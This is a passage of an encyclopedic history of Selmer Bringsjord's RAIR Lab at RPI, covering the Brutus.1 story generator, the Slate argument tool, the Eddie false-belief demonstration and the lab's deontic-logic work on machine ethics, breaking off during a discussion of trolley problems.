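# History of the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab under Selmer Bringsjord

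## From the Minds and Machines Laboratory to the RAIR Lab, 1987 to 2002

The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Laboratory is a research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), a private university in Troy, New York. Its members build artificial intelligence that reaches conclusions by formal proof. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher by training, has directed the lab for as long as it has had that name. Its work ranges from applied projects to questions such as whether human beings are machines. According to the lab's profile, RPI's *Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Laboratory*, reasoning unifies this work because all the tools and systems are based on it.

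People in AI safety know the lab mostly for machine ethics, especially its attempts to make a robot prove that an action is permitted before taking it. That work began in the mid-2000s. By then, Bringsjord had spent more than a decade in an earlier laboratory, much of it working on a program that wrote short stories about betrayal.

His sponsors, listed in ExpertFile's *Selmer Bringsjord*, include foundations, AT&T, IBM and Apple, along with several arms of the US government. Four of these recur throughout the lab's history:

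- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds speculative technology for the Pentagon.
- ONR, the Office of Naval Research, pays for science and engineering of use to the Navy and Marine Corps.
- AFOSR, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, funds basic research for the Air Force, much of it in universities.
- ARDA, the Advanced Research and Development Activity, funded research for the US intelligence agencies. It later became DTO and then IARPA.

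### Proof as a way of building AI

Logic-based AI systems store knowledge as formulas and draw conclusions with rules of inference. The main alternative is to train a system, such as a neural network, on data until it picks up useful patterns. Bringsjord's essay on computer games, *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* (c. 2000), illustrated the logical approach with the wumpus world, a textbook puzzle in which an agent searches a grid of squares for gold. One square holds a monster, the wumpus, and the agent dies if it enters that square. The only warning is a stench in the wumpus's square and the squares next to it.

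Write S(1,2) for "there is a stench in column 1, row 2" and W(1,3) for "the wumpus is in column 1, row 3". The agent has visited three squares and smelled something in only one of them, so it stores S(1,2), not-S(1,1) and not-S(2,1). The inference then runs as follows:

1. A stench in (1,2) means the wumpus is there or next door: W(1,1) or W(1,2) or W(2,2) or W(1,3).
2. No stench in (1,1) rules out (1,1) and its neighbours, so not-W(1,1) and not-W(1,2).
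3. No stench in (2,1) rules out (2,1) and its neighbours, so not-W(2,2).
4. One possibility from the first line survives: W(1,3).

The agent has located the wumpus without ever seeing it.

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for such a derivation. A user supplies the premises and a target formula, here W(1,3). Many provers then add the denial of the target to the premises and draw consequences until two of them contradict each other. Here that happens quickly, because excluding all four squares leaves the stench without a source. The output is a proof that a person or a second program can check line by line. The proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If the agent's sensor missed a smell in (2,1), the proof would still be valid, but acting on its conclusion might kill the agent. In a richer language such as first-order logic, which adds individuals,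 relations and the words "all" and "some", a prover may run forever when no proof exists.

Bringsjord's students built physical robots that won the wumpus world game. He noted that in one case the wumpus was a figurine wearing a modified picture of his face.

### A philosopher who built machines

Bringsjord earned his first degree at the University of Pennsylvania and his doctorate at Brown University, both in philosophy. His adviser at Brown was Roderick Chisholm, one of the leading American metaphysicians of the period. Academic Tree's *Selmer Bringsjord* dates his thesis, "The Failure of Computationalism", to 1987. Computationalism is the view that thinking is a form of computation, so that the right program would have a mind. Bringsjord has argued against this view ever since, while also writing programs professionally.

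Bringsjord joined RPI in 1987, according to his own biographical note and SUNY Poly's *RPI's Selmer Bringsjörd delivers April President's Lecture* (2013). But in August 2002 RPI credited him with 14 years' service, which would put his arrival in 1988. By 1998 he was associate professor of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and he directed the Minds and Machines Laboratory.

Bringsjord's interest in mechanical storytelling came out of his own fiction. As a doctoral student he began a Tom Clancy-style thriller. He told Brown Alumni Magazine that he had used logic to break the genre down into templates, then fitted a plot about Soviet and American spies to them. Penguin published the novel as *Soft Wars*.

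### Brutus.1

The Luce Foundation, Apple, IBM, RPI and the National Science Foundation supported the storytelling project. By the time Bringsjord described it in his essay *Chess is Too Easy* (1998), in MIT Technology Review, he had spent seven of a planned ten years and about $750,000 on it. His chief collaborator was David Ferrucci, a senior scientist at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center. Adam Lally, a software engineer at a company in Troy, worked with them on Brutus.1, then the latest version, which they named after Caesar's betrayer. It produced stories of up to 500 words.

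Their premise was that a storytelling program needs a great literary theme, and that someone must first put the theme into mathematics. They chose betrayal. In the book about the project, *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* (2000), Bringsjord and Ferrucci gave as one of their aims to silence those who thought logic had no place in "the emotional world of creativity". They worked out a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for one person to betray another, and then put the idea into code. Noah Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.3*, a section of a draft book on digital media, reprinted that code. Its clauses amount to this:

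1. There is an evil goal, with the betrayer as its agent and an evil plan for reaching it.
2. The plan includes an act of saying something.
3. The plan also includes an act of thwarting, which prevents some further goal.
4. That further goal belongs to the person betrayed.
5. The betrayer's lie consists in voicing support for it.
6. The person betrayed believes the lie.

The best-known Brutus story concerns Dave Striver, a doctoral student who needs three signatures on his dissertation. Professor Hart praises the thesis and promises to sign, but sits motionless at the defence while the other examiners wait. Afterwards Hart is alone in his office, sad about Dave's failure and wondering how to help.

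Ronald de Sousa's review of *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* in the journal *Computational Linguistics* described the four stages in which Brutus.1 produced such a text. The program first found characters who fitted the theme. It then generated the plot by having each character carry out a stored plan subject to if-then rules. Under one rule, a committee member signs the thesis if the chairman has asked and the request is still pending. Hart's plan consists of two actions, the lie and the refusal to sign, and succeeds if Striver's defence fails. A story grammar then put the events in order. In a simplified version of this grammar, the top line defines a story as a setting, the goals and plans, the betrayer's evil act and the victim's final state, and lower lines break each of these into particular kinds of sentence. Finally, the program chose the words using what Bringsjord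 and Ferrucci called literary augmented grammars, which attach imagery and rhetorical effects to sentence structure.

Much of the charm comes from that last stage. The simplified grammar alone produces a short, flat summary in which Dave loves his university, Hart makes a promise and breaks it, and Dave is crushed. The summary includes the ivy-covered towers but leaves out Hart's trustful eyes and his self-deception.

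In 1999 Brutus.1 entered a writing contest on America Online, then a leading internet service. According to RPI's press release *Creativity Ex Machina?*, members would write up to 500 words on self-betrayal between 23 September and 23 October, and the machine's story would join the finalists under a pseudonym. The site's staff picked four human stories from 390 contributors. Some 2,000 people voted on which of the five stories a computer had written, and about 25 percent were right.

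Random guessing among the five stories would have scored 20 percent, so readers could hardly tell the program's story from the others. But the contest tested the prose of only one story, and it did not show how much of that prose the program had contributed.

### How much of the story was the program's?

Wardrip-Fruin granted that Brutus stories read far better than those of earlier generators, but he went through the code in the book and found that Brutus.1 did not use the definition of betrayal given above. The working program had a simpler frame with seven slots: the two people, a goal for each, a lie, a place and an evil action. It left out the evil plan and the victim's belief in the lie.

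The program filled the slots by searching its store for two characters who already fitted, rather than by inventing any. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written those characters to fit, even giving each one its own version of every action, so the "simulation" of the plot could end in only one way. Bringsjord had told *The New York Times* that the story took seconds to produce. Wardrip-Fruin replied that it was really composed during the much longer time the two men spent preparing the pieces. He concluded that Brutus had "the rough shape of a literary hoax", and suspected that it had fooled its makers too.

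Wardrip-Fruin's most damaging point was that the formal account of betrayal, which Bringsjord and Ferrucci had presented as the key advance, created no characters, events or sentences. It only matched material already in the store, and picking a character at random would have worked as well. They had promised that later versions would generate specific people and objects from general concepts, but he noted that they did not explain how. Judging by the code, his criticism holds for Brutus.1. It does not undermine the definition as philosophical analysis, and defining moral notions exactly enough for a program to use later became central to the lab's work.

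Bringsjord has never held that Brutus is creative. He and Ferrucci wrote that they were aiming for "the appearance of creativity", and believed real creativity to be beyond computation. In The World's *Computer artist* (2013), a broadcast first aired in 2011, he said, "The machine is just doing what you've programmed it to do." He was less careful in the contest release, where he declared that computers can create literature. A year earlier, in *Chess is Too Easy*, he had argued that first-rate storytelling would always belong to human beings, because an author has to feel what it is like to be a character and no machine will ever feel anything.

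Bringsjord proposed the Lovelace Test as the standard for real creativity, naming it after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who held that computers cannot originate anything. A program passes if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fluke, and its designer cannot explain how the output came about, even when given as much time as is reasonably needed. Brutus.1 fails because its designers could account for every line.

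De Sousa admired the program but thought the philosophy around it was much weaker. He argued that if human brains are neural networks, and neural networks are equivalent to ordinary computers, then ordinary computers can be creative, because people are. Bringsjord and Ferrucci have to reject one of those premises, and de Sousa found that their arguments mostly assumed what they set out to prove. He also suggested that Brutus looks mechanical only because it is small and they explained it so well. A larger and more varied system might be too opaque to look mechanical. The Lovelace Test is open to a similar objection, since it makes a machine's creativity depend partly on what its designer fails to understand. Wardrip-Fruin raised a related worry about the book's notion of "creative distance", the perceived gap between a program's starting data and its output. By that measure, almost any statistical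 method running on enough data would seem creative.

Bringsjord did not expect statistical methods to get far with characters or drama. In the essay on computer games, he assumed that no sensible person still thought neural networks would learn by themselves to assemble convincing characters. This engineering forecast was wrong, since language models now write fluent fiction without a formal definition of any theme. He has not given up his claims about consciousness, which are a separate matter.

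### The change of name

The Minds and Machines Laboratory became the RAIR Lab sometime between the summer of 2000 and August 2002. RPI used the older name in the 1999 contest release. Bringsjord still used it in the essay on computer games, which he finished no earlier than July 2000, since it cites an article dated 12 July of that year. The new name appears in RPI's *Selmer Bringsjord Named Chair of the Department of Cognitive Sciences at Rensselaer* (2002), a release dated 20 August.

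The simplest reading is that RPI renamed the Minds & Machines Laboratory the RAIR Lab and did not found a second lab, but this is inferred mainly from the wording of two RPI texts. *Selmer Bringsjord*, an old, undated biography, says the Minds & Machines Laboratory "performs research in cognitive robotics, gaming, and artificial intelligence", and a 2002 release uses the same description for the RAIR Lab. The biography also credits Bringsjord with systems that are "literarily creative", which became "literally creative" in the release, apparently by mistake. Whoever wrote the release probably worked from the old text and changed the lab's name. Both labs also had the same director and the same subject. A founding document could still show that they were separate labs.

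The release marked Bringsjord's appointment as head of his department. He told the student newspaper, The Polytechnic (*Five new chairs appointed*, 2002), that he meant to hire "more first-rate minds" and set up a doctorate in cognitive science, at or above the level of the departments at MIT and Johns Hopkins. He was still chair in April 2013. Sergei Nirenburg held the post by the time *AI Magazine* published its Winter 2017 issue, according to RPI's *HASS professors offer insights on cognitive science*.

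Bringsjord has also held appointments in computer science and in the Lally School of Management & Technology, RPI's business school. DeepAI's *Selmer Bringsjord*, an outside profile, also lists the title Professor of Logic & Philosophy, but his RPI faculty page, *Selmer Bringsjord*, lists only computer science and Lally as his other affiliations.

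## Reasoning systems for defence, intelligence and industry, 2002 to 2012

After the change of name, the lab took on projects for the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and IBM. It built a program that helped analysts construct arguments, designed a machine that would learn from textbooks, and created a character in an online world that could reason about other people's beliefs. In each case, a program or a person had to translate English into formulas before a theorem prover could use it.

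### Slate

Bringsjord and two doctoral students, Andrew Shilliday and Joshua Taylor, designed Slate to help intelligence analysts defend the courses of action they recommend. Work began around 2003 with money from ARDA's programme Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. RPI was a subcontractor to Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor. ARDA's successors, DTO and then IARPA, continued the support.

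The user puts statements on a screen and draws arrows from premises to conclusions. Slate then looks for a proof that the conclusion follows. If it does not follow, Slate may find a countermodel, which is a possible situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Most of the search programs Slate used were written outside the lab, including SNARK and OTTER for proofs and Paradox for countermodels.

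*Slate* (Bringsjord, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates the program on a logic puzzle. Aunt Agatha is dead, and the killer must be Agatha herself, Charles or the butler, the only people who live in her mansion. Killers hate their victims and are never richer than them. Agatha hates everyone except the butler, and Charles hates nobody whom Agatha hates. The butler hates everyone Agatha hates and everyone who is not richer than Agatha. Nobody hates everyone.

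The user first suspects the butler, and Slate reports a contradiction. If the butler did it, he is not richer than Agatha, so he hates himself. He also hates Agatha and Charles, because Agatha does, so he hates everyone, which the puzzle rules out. The user then tries Charles. Slate finds no proof and draws a countermodel in which Agatha killed herself. The user, who had not considered suicide, asks for a proof of it and gets one. Charles is innocent because Agatha hates herself, so Charles does not hate her.

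Slate also needed a way to read real intelligence reports, which are less tidy than puzzles. Bringsjord had written a test case for ARDA called "Well-Logger #1", based on real thefts of well-loggers, instruments for surveying boreholes. Many well-loggers contain enough radioactive material for a dirty bomb. The analyst in the test case receives 14 premises and a table, and must choose and justify one of 12 recommendations to superiors who can order a police operation.

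Bringsjord, Arkoudas and colleagues (2007), in *Reporting On Some Logic-Based Machine Reading Research*, followed one of the simplest premises through the system. It states that anyone with a sufficient amount of iridium, at least k curies, has suitable raw material. Slate handled it in three steps:

1. **Controlled English.** A person rewrites the premise in a restricted part of English in which every sentence translates into exactly one formula. Slate used Attempto Controlled English, which has a fixed grammar and lets users add vocabulary. The result was "If a person x has some sufficient iridium then x has some raw material."
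2. **Discourse structures.** Software turns this sentence into a record of the things it mentions and what it asserts about them. Such a record keeps track of which words refer to the same thing, so the x who has the iridium is also the x who has the raw material.
3. **Logical formulas.** Software translates the record into multi-sorted logic, a version of first-order logic that divides individuals into kinds. The first translation is long, because it includes grammatical details such as the fact that people can be counted and iridium cannot. A clean-up stage then shortens it to: ∀x∀y ((Person(x) ∧ Iridium(y) ∧ Has(x,y)) → ∃z (Raw(z) ∧ Material(z) ∧ Has(x,z))).

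In words, any person who has any iridium has some raw material. Bringsjord and colleagues called this a correct formalization of the premise, but it omits the amount. The human rewriting dropped the threshold of k curies and kept only the word "sufficient", which the clean-up then removed. Taken literally, the formula implies that someone with a speck of iridium has the raw material for a bomb. The proof checker could not have caught the mistake because it was in a premise.

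Once the formulas were in place, the analyst still had to build the argument, which Slate then checked. The first reading step was also still manual in 2008. Whoever did it had to know the controlled language's syntax thoroughly, and usually had to give up complicated tenses to preserve the meaning. The lab was seeking funding to automate it.

Slate could also import data from outside, which mattered because agencies store the same facts in different forms. One database might record calls between telephone numbers, and another calls between people. The lab's method linked them with an explicit axiom stating that a call was made from number x to number y if and only if the owner of x called the owner of y. An analyst could see that this assumed only owners use their phones, and could object that people sometimes borrow them.

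Slate had a nine-point scale for uncertain premises, from "Certainly False" to "Certain". The user rated the evidence and the individual inferences by hand, and the program carried the ratings through to the conclusion. The lab preferred this scale to numerical probabilities because psychologists had found that people do not reason according to probability theory. That finding is a reason to make the scale easy to use, but it does not show that the ratings are accurate.

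The lab tested Slate on forty RPI undergraduates, half using the program and half using pencil and paper. Each student attempted three problems, and Bringsjord and colleagues reported detailed results for the hardest. In that problem, exactly one of these statements is true: "if there is a king in the hand, there is an ace", and "if there isn't a king in the hand, there is an ace". There cannot be an ace, though most people conclude that there is one. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since one of the two statements is false and both have "there is an ace" as their second part, there is no ace.

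With Slate, 75 percent of the students got this right, compared with 11 percent of those using pencil and paper. The Slate users took longer, averaging 7.3 minutes compared with 4.5. The lab's explanation was that students with pencil and paper fell into the trap and merely elaborated on their first answer, while the Slate users had countermodels to work through.

The gap is large, but no whole number of students out of twenty makes 11 percent, so the lab may have left some out (two out of eighteen would fit). The result shows that a program with a built-in theorem prover can help people avoid a logical error, but not that it helps analysts reach better recommendations, since the students were not analysts and the problem was already close to logical form. The lab reported great success with intelligence case studies but gave no figures, and it acknowledged that one experiment could not settle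 how well Slate worked. According to Taylor, RPI later used Slate in its introductory and intermediate logic classes.

### Poised-for Learning

Konstantine Arkoudas, a research assistant professor at RPI, led the second project with Bringsjord. In his doctoral work at MIT, he had developed a family of computer languages for writing and checking proofs. One of them, Athena, already checked the individual inferences in Slate, and he and Bringsjord wanted to use it in a machine that could learn by reading.

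ArtsJournal's *A Machine That Learns By Reading* dates the Pentagon contract to the autumn of 2004. DARPA provided $400,000 for the first year, with two optional years that would bring the total to $1.2 million, according to the RPI release *Learning and Reading by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2005). The machine was then still being designed. Bringsjord said the goal was for it to read books, answer questions about them in English and explain its answers. According to NBC News' *Teaching computers to read no simple task*, he hoped to have it reading basic algebra and astronomy texts within three years. Later versions might read military plans and adjust to events during a battle.

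The lab already judged machines by tests, an approach it called psychometric AI, and had built a robot called PERI that could pass part of a standard IQ test. Poised-for Learning started from the question of what a good reader has in mind before any test begins. The lab proposed that someone has learned a text when they already hold methods for producing correct answers to questions about it, along with proofs of those answers. If so, an examiner might one day inspect a machine's memory instead of testing it.

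The system turns text and diagrams into an internal representation and adds its prior knowledge. It then generates questions for itself, as good students do, and uses them to prepare proof methods. When it receives a real question, it runs the appropriate method and gives the answer and its justification in English.

Bringsjord and his co-authors illustrated this with an imaginary reader named Hugh, who has studied a picture of the solar system. Someone asks him whether all the planets inside the asteroid belt are smaller than the sun. From the picture, Hugh can tell that these planets are Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, and that Mercury, Venus and Mars are smaller than the sun. He has not settled whether Earth is too, but he remembers that it is roughly the same size as one of two other planets. He also knows that anything roughly the same size as something smaller than the sun is itself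 smaller than the sun. His prepared method therefore considers each of the two planets that Earth might match. In both cases Earth is smaller than the sun, so the answer is yes.

Hugh builds this proof only after the question comes, using a procedure called a method in Athena. This method also needs smaller methods to handle each case, and an "inspect" step that looks up facts in a stored diagram. Reading from diagrams was new to Athena, and the lab developed a separate system called Vivid for reasoning with them. Vivid allows the value "unknown" as well as true and false, so a diagram can leave the size of Jupiter unspecified.

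The example code in the 2007 paper looks more like a sketch than a working program. The text lists Venus and Mars as Earth's possible matches, but the code lists Venus and Mercury. The code's premise is that Earth is "roughly the same size" as one of them, while its two cases assume "the same size", which is a different relation in the code. The paper also leaves out the smaller methods that would finish each case. More importantly, people wrote all of this by hand, so the example doesn't show the hard part of the project, which was getting a machine to produce such a method from a book.

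It is unclear whether DARPA paid for the optional years. The 2007 paper acknowledges DARPA among several funders but does not mention those years. The project certainly produced a theory of learning, an illustrative method and the research on diagrams. The RAIR Lab (2022) lists Vivid as a 2009 paper by Arkoudas and Bringsjord in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Bringsjord had hoped that by about 2008 a machine would read an astronomy book and answer questions about it, but no such demonstration has been published.

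DARPA tried again in 2009 with far more money. Defense Industry Daily reported contracts in the new machine-reading programme of $23.7 million for IBM and $29.7 million for BBN Technologies. This programme also fell short of its plan. Israel (2015), who led one of its three large teams, recalled in *Machine Reading* that DARPA intended it to run for five years but it lasted three.

### Eddie

In March 2008 the lab presented Eddie, a four-year-old boy character in Second Life, an online world where people usually control the characters. IBM and other sponsors supported the work. Bringsjord led a team that included Shilliday, Taylor and a third doctoral student, Micah Clark, along with two undergraduates, Ed Charpentier and Alexander Bringsjord. Their software translated English conversations in Second Life into logic, passed the result to a theorem prover, and moved Eddie by simulating a human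 player's keystrokes.

The team gave Eddie a false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. In the version described in The Polytechnic's *Researchers create child AI simulation* (2008), one person puts a teddy bear in Box A while another watches. The second person leaves, and the first moves the bear to Box B. Eddie has to predict where the second person will look for the bear when they return. The right answer is Box A, but young children usually say Box B, because that is where the bear is. Most children over four get it right.

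To reach the right answer by proof, Eddie has to keep track of both the bear and what the second person believes about it. The event calculus handles the bear. It is a first-order logic for stating which events happen when, and which facts they start or end. Putting the bear in Box A starts the fact that it is there, and the fact continues until some later event ends it. Arkoudas and Bringsjord added modal operators for perception, knowledge and belief. Call the person who leaves Sally and the one who stays Anne. In outline, the proof runs like this:

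1. Sally sees Anne put the bear in Box A, so Sally knows that this happened.
2. She also knows that putting something in a box starts the fact that it is there. So she knows, and therefore believes, that the bear is in Box A.
3. Anne moves the bear while Sally is out. The move ends the fact that the bear is in Box A, but Sally does not see it and has no other way to learn of it.
4. People keep a belief until they come to believe that something has changed. So Sally still believes that the bear is in Box A.
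5. She wants the bear and will look where she believes it is, so she will look in Box A.

Eddie goes through these steps in his own mind, so the result is a belief about a belief, B(Eddie, B(Sally, in(bear, A))). He also holds B(Eddie, in(bear, B)). The two beliefs are consistent because the first is about Sally's view of the world and the second is about the bear's location. A version of the logic without belief operators could express only that the bear is in Box A or that it is in Box B, and could not represent Sally's mistake in this way.

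Eddie first got the answer wrong. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008), the team said that he had answered as a small child would, and that his mind could be "improved" in an instant so that he predicted correctly on a second run. Some press accounts left out the first attempt. Futurismic's *Second Life artificial intelligence passes basic cognitive test* described a version with a gun and two suitcases and reported only the correct answer. Eddie's designers had supplied the reasoning behind both answers, but readers could easily have thought the program had worked out for itself that other people have minds.

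*Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests*, a later paper by logicians, used valid rules to derive children's typical wrong answers, on the assumption that the children reason from their own point of view throughout. On this account, a child who says Box B makes no logical error but answers a different question from the one asked.

The logician Torben Braüner examined the lab's account more closely in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in the Smarties and Sally-Anne Tasks* (2014). He credited Arkoudas and Bringsjord with avoiding a common flaw in logics of belief, the assumption that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. But he noted that they had described their computer proof only briefly, and that none of their rules explicitly represented the shift from one person's perspective to another's, which he regarded as central to the test. His own system marks whose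 perspective each statement belongs to. His criticism concerns the lab's explanation of the reasoning and does not affect the answer, which was correct.

In 2008 Bringsjord said he wanted to build more interesting and useful characters, not to explain how people actually behave. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) made a larger claim in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, presenting the work as probably the first robust model in formal logic of both passing and failing the false-belief test. They acknowledged that other researchers had already built computer models of the test, some as early as 2000. The demonstration offered no evidence that children's minds change in something like the way Eddie's rules did, and Eddie would need such evidence to serve as a model of children.

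Eddie's reasoning slowed as he accumulated knowledge, according to iTnews' *Child-like intelligence created in Second Life*. To speed it up, Bringsjord and Arkoudas hoped to divide the search for proofs among the processors of RPI's new supercomputer. Their ultimate aim was a version of the holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* where people walk among simulated characters, and Bringsjord told The Polytechnic that all they needed was the money. He imagined police negotiators practising there against a synthetic hostage-taker who could reason about what they were thinking.

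He also saw uses for such characters in education and homeland defence. In August 2007 he had published an opinion piece, *Only a Technology Triad Can Tame Terror*, in favour of fighting terrorism with pervasive sensors, automated reasoners and autonomous lethal robots.

The lab kept working on the logic of belief after Eddie. The character had needed only one level of nesting, a belief about someone else's belief. In harder versions of the test, Sally secretly watches Anne move the bear, or Anne secretly watches Sally watching, and each change adds a level. In 2019, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, with support from ONR and AFOSR, reported that their theorem prover, ShadowProver, could handle any number of levels. By then the lab had also added an obligation operator to this family of languages for its work on robot ethics.

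## Making machines prove that an action is permitted: the lab's work on ethics since 2005

The lab's work on robot ethics began before Eddie. In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Paul Bello, then also at the lab, presented a symposium paper on controlling robots with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) set out the general method, in which a robot performs an action only if it can prove the action permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. The Air Force's research laboratory at Rome, New York, supported the work.

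Their main argument was that a proof gives better grounds for trusting a robot than testing does. A robot that passes every test may still misbehave in the next situation, whereas a proof covers every situation that fits its premises. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) told an audience that "Logic is our only hope". The paper was milder and allowed that some other approach might succeed.

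### Two robots in a hospital

The paper's example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who should recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the drug to save money. The hospital has four possible codes:

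| Code | What it requires |
|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end the life support |
| J* | Everything in J, and R2 ought to delay the drug |
| O | R2 ought not to delay the drug |
| O* | Everything in O, and R1 ought not to end the life support |

In the best outcome, both patients get their treatment. The prover tries to derive this outcome from each code and succeeds only for O*. Under O, R2 gives the drug, but the code does not determine what R1 does.

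The proof assumes that the robots meet their obligations, and people ranked the outcomes beforehand. The prover therefore showed which code guarantees the outcome people had ranked best, not that killing a patient for organs is wrong. This could be useful for a long code whose consequences are hard to see, but here a reader can find the answer without a computer.

If a robot cannot reach a verdict, it stops while people investigate with an interactive system such as Slate or Athena. Bringsjord wrote in his slides that people were needed because "machines are such dim reasoners", and on one slide he claimed that no ordinary computer could do ethical reasoning.

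The paper also raised a difficulty that Roderick Chisholm, Bringsjord's doctoral adviser, had published in 1963. A surgeon named Jones ought to operate, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones does not operate. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that he ought to tell the patient, while the last two imply that he ought not. The logic rules out conflicting obligations, so an ordinary failure of duty produces a contradiction. Any robot that works with people will encounter such failures, and in classical logic a contradiction lets a prover derive any statement, including one that permits harm.

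### The Navy's grant

In 2014 the idea gained much more support through an ONR award under the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department programme for teams from several universities. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the project, and Tufts lists Brown, RPI, Georgetown and Yale as partners. Tucker (2014) reported in Defense One that the team would receive $7.5 million over five years, but the universities' announcements gave no figure. Bello, by then at ONR, was the programme officer.

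RPI worked on the project's logic. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), each of a robot's decisions would first go through a very fast ethical check, and hard cases would trigger slower reasoning in richer logics. In the release's example, a robot medic carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot has to decide whether to stop, and then whether it may apply traction, which will be extremely painful but could prevent fatal bleeding.

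Bringsjord argued that robots need this deeper reasoning because no finite set of rules can cover every situation in war. A prover can combine rules in ways nobody foresaw, but its conclusions still depend on the premises people give it. Bringsjord worked on the project with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, then a postdoctoral researcher, and Mei Si, who modelled emotions. They planned to demonstrate two robots in Chicago that May, one that acted on a desire for revenge and one whose moral logic stopped it from doing so.

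Bertram Malle, the psychologist who led Brown's part of the project, viewed morality differently. He told Brown University that it would be a grave mistake to hope to build "a single moral module in a robot". He expected moral competence to come from a network of processes, including perception, learning and communication. The project could accommodate both views, since a robot medic also has to perceive the injured Marine correctly.

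### The language

The lab's main language for ethics is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give its full grammar. Like the language behind Eddie, it builds on the event calculus. It divides things into sorts, including agents, moments, events and fluents, which are facts that can start and end. It also separates action types, such as eating, from actions, such as Jack's eating. Its operators include:

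- K(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ.
- B(a, t, φ): agent a believes at time t that φ.
- I(a, t, φ): agent a intends at time t that φ.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): if φ holds, agent a ought at time t to see to χ.

The last operator ties each obligation to a situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that this blocks the standard contradictions in deontic logic. A user forbids an action by writing that the agent ought not to do it.

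One rule of inference leads from obligation to intention:

B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)), O(a, t, φ, χ) ⟹ K(a, t, I(a, t, χ))

Suppose the medic believes that the Marine is bleeding and that it ought to help a bleeding Marine. If it does have that obligation, then under the rule it knows that it intends to help. The rule describes an ideal agent, since people often recognize a duty without intending to act on it.

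DCEC also idealizes belief by assuming, unlike the logic behind Eddie, that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The rationale is that this assumption suits organizations and other deliberate reasoners better than it suits ordinary people.

### ShadowProver

An ordinary theorem prover can reason incorrectly about operators such as K. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. A first-order prover that treats "knows" as an ordinary relation can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", because they are the same person, and derive that the detective knows Moe is the killer. This contradicts the premises.

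ShadowProver, which Govindarajulu wrote, prevents the substitution by hiding what the detective knows. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, call this shadowing. The program works in a loop:

1. It replaces every modal formula with a simple placeholder that has no internal parts.
2. It calls SNARK, a first-order prover, which looks for a proof using the placeholders.
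3. If SNARK fails, the program returns to the original formulas. It applies the rules for the modal operators and also reasons within each agent's beliefs.
4. It adds whatever it has derived and starts again. If it has derived nothing new, it reports failure.

For example, suppose John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes he is both happy and smiling. In the first round, the two premises become p and q and the goal becomes r, so SNARK cannot prove the goal. ShadowProver then reasons within John's beliefs to combine the two, and adds the combined belief to the premises. In the next round, this premise also becomes r, so SNARK proves the goal immediately.

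In 2019 Govindarajulu and his co-authors had not yet proved that the method was sound and complete, meaning that it never proves something that does not follow and never misses a proof that exists. A person can check any proof that ShadowProver produces, but a failed search leaves no proof to check. The lab's best-known ethical program relies partly on failed searches.

### Automating double effect

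The doctrine of double effect concerns acts that do both good and harm. The medic's traction is a simple case, since the pain is a side effect of saving the Marine's life. In the formulas below, Γ is the stored knowledge, σ the situation, α the action and H the time at which the program stops looking ahead. The function μ gives the value of a fact at a given moment. "Γ ⊢" means that Γ proves what follows, and "Γ ⊬" that it does not. The conditions are:

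1. The action is not forbidden: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The printed formula has another "not" before the O, apparently by mistake.
2. The good outweighs the bad by more than a threshold γ: Γ ⊢ Σ (μ of the facts α starts − μ of the facts α ends) > γ, adding up every moment after t until H.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect g, so Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some later moment y. It intends no bad effect b, so Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every such moment.
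4. No bad effect is a means to a good one: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)), where ▷ stands for "is a means to".
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the act. This has no formula, because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances was too hard to automate.

There are matching versions of conditions 3 and 4 for acts that end a good or bad state instead of starting one.

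The 2006 method required a robot to prove that its action was permissible. The first condition and half of the third reverse that burden, because a robot meets them if it fails to prove that the action is forbidden or that it has a bad intention. It can therefore pass because a rule is missing or because the search for a proof stopped too soon.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two trolley problems from a psychological study. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill P3.

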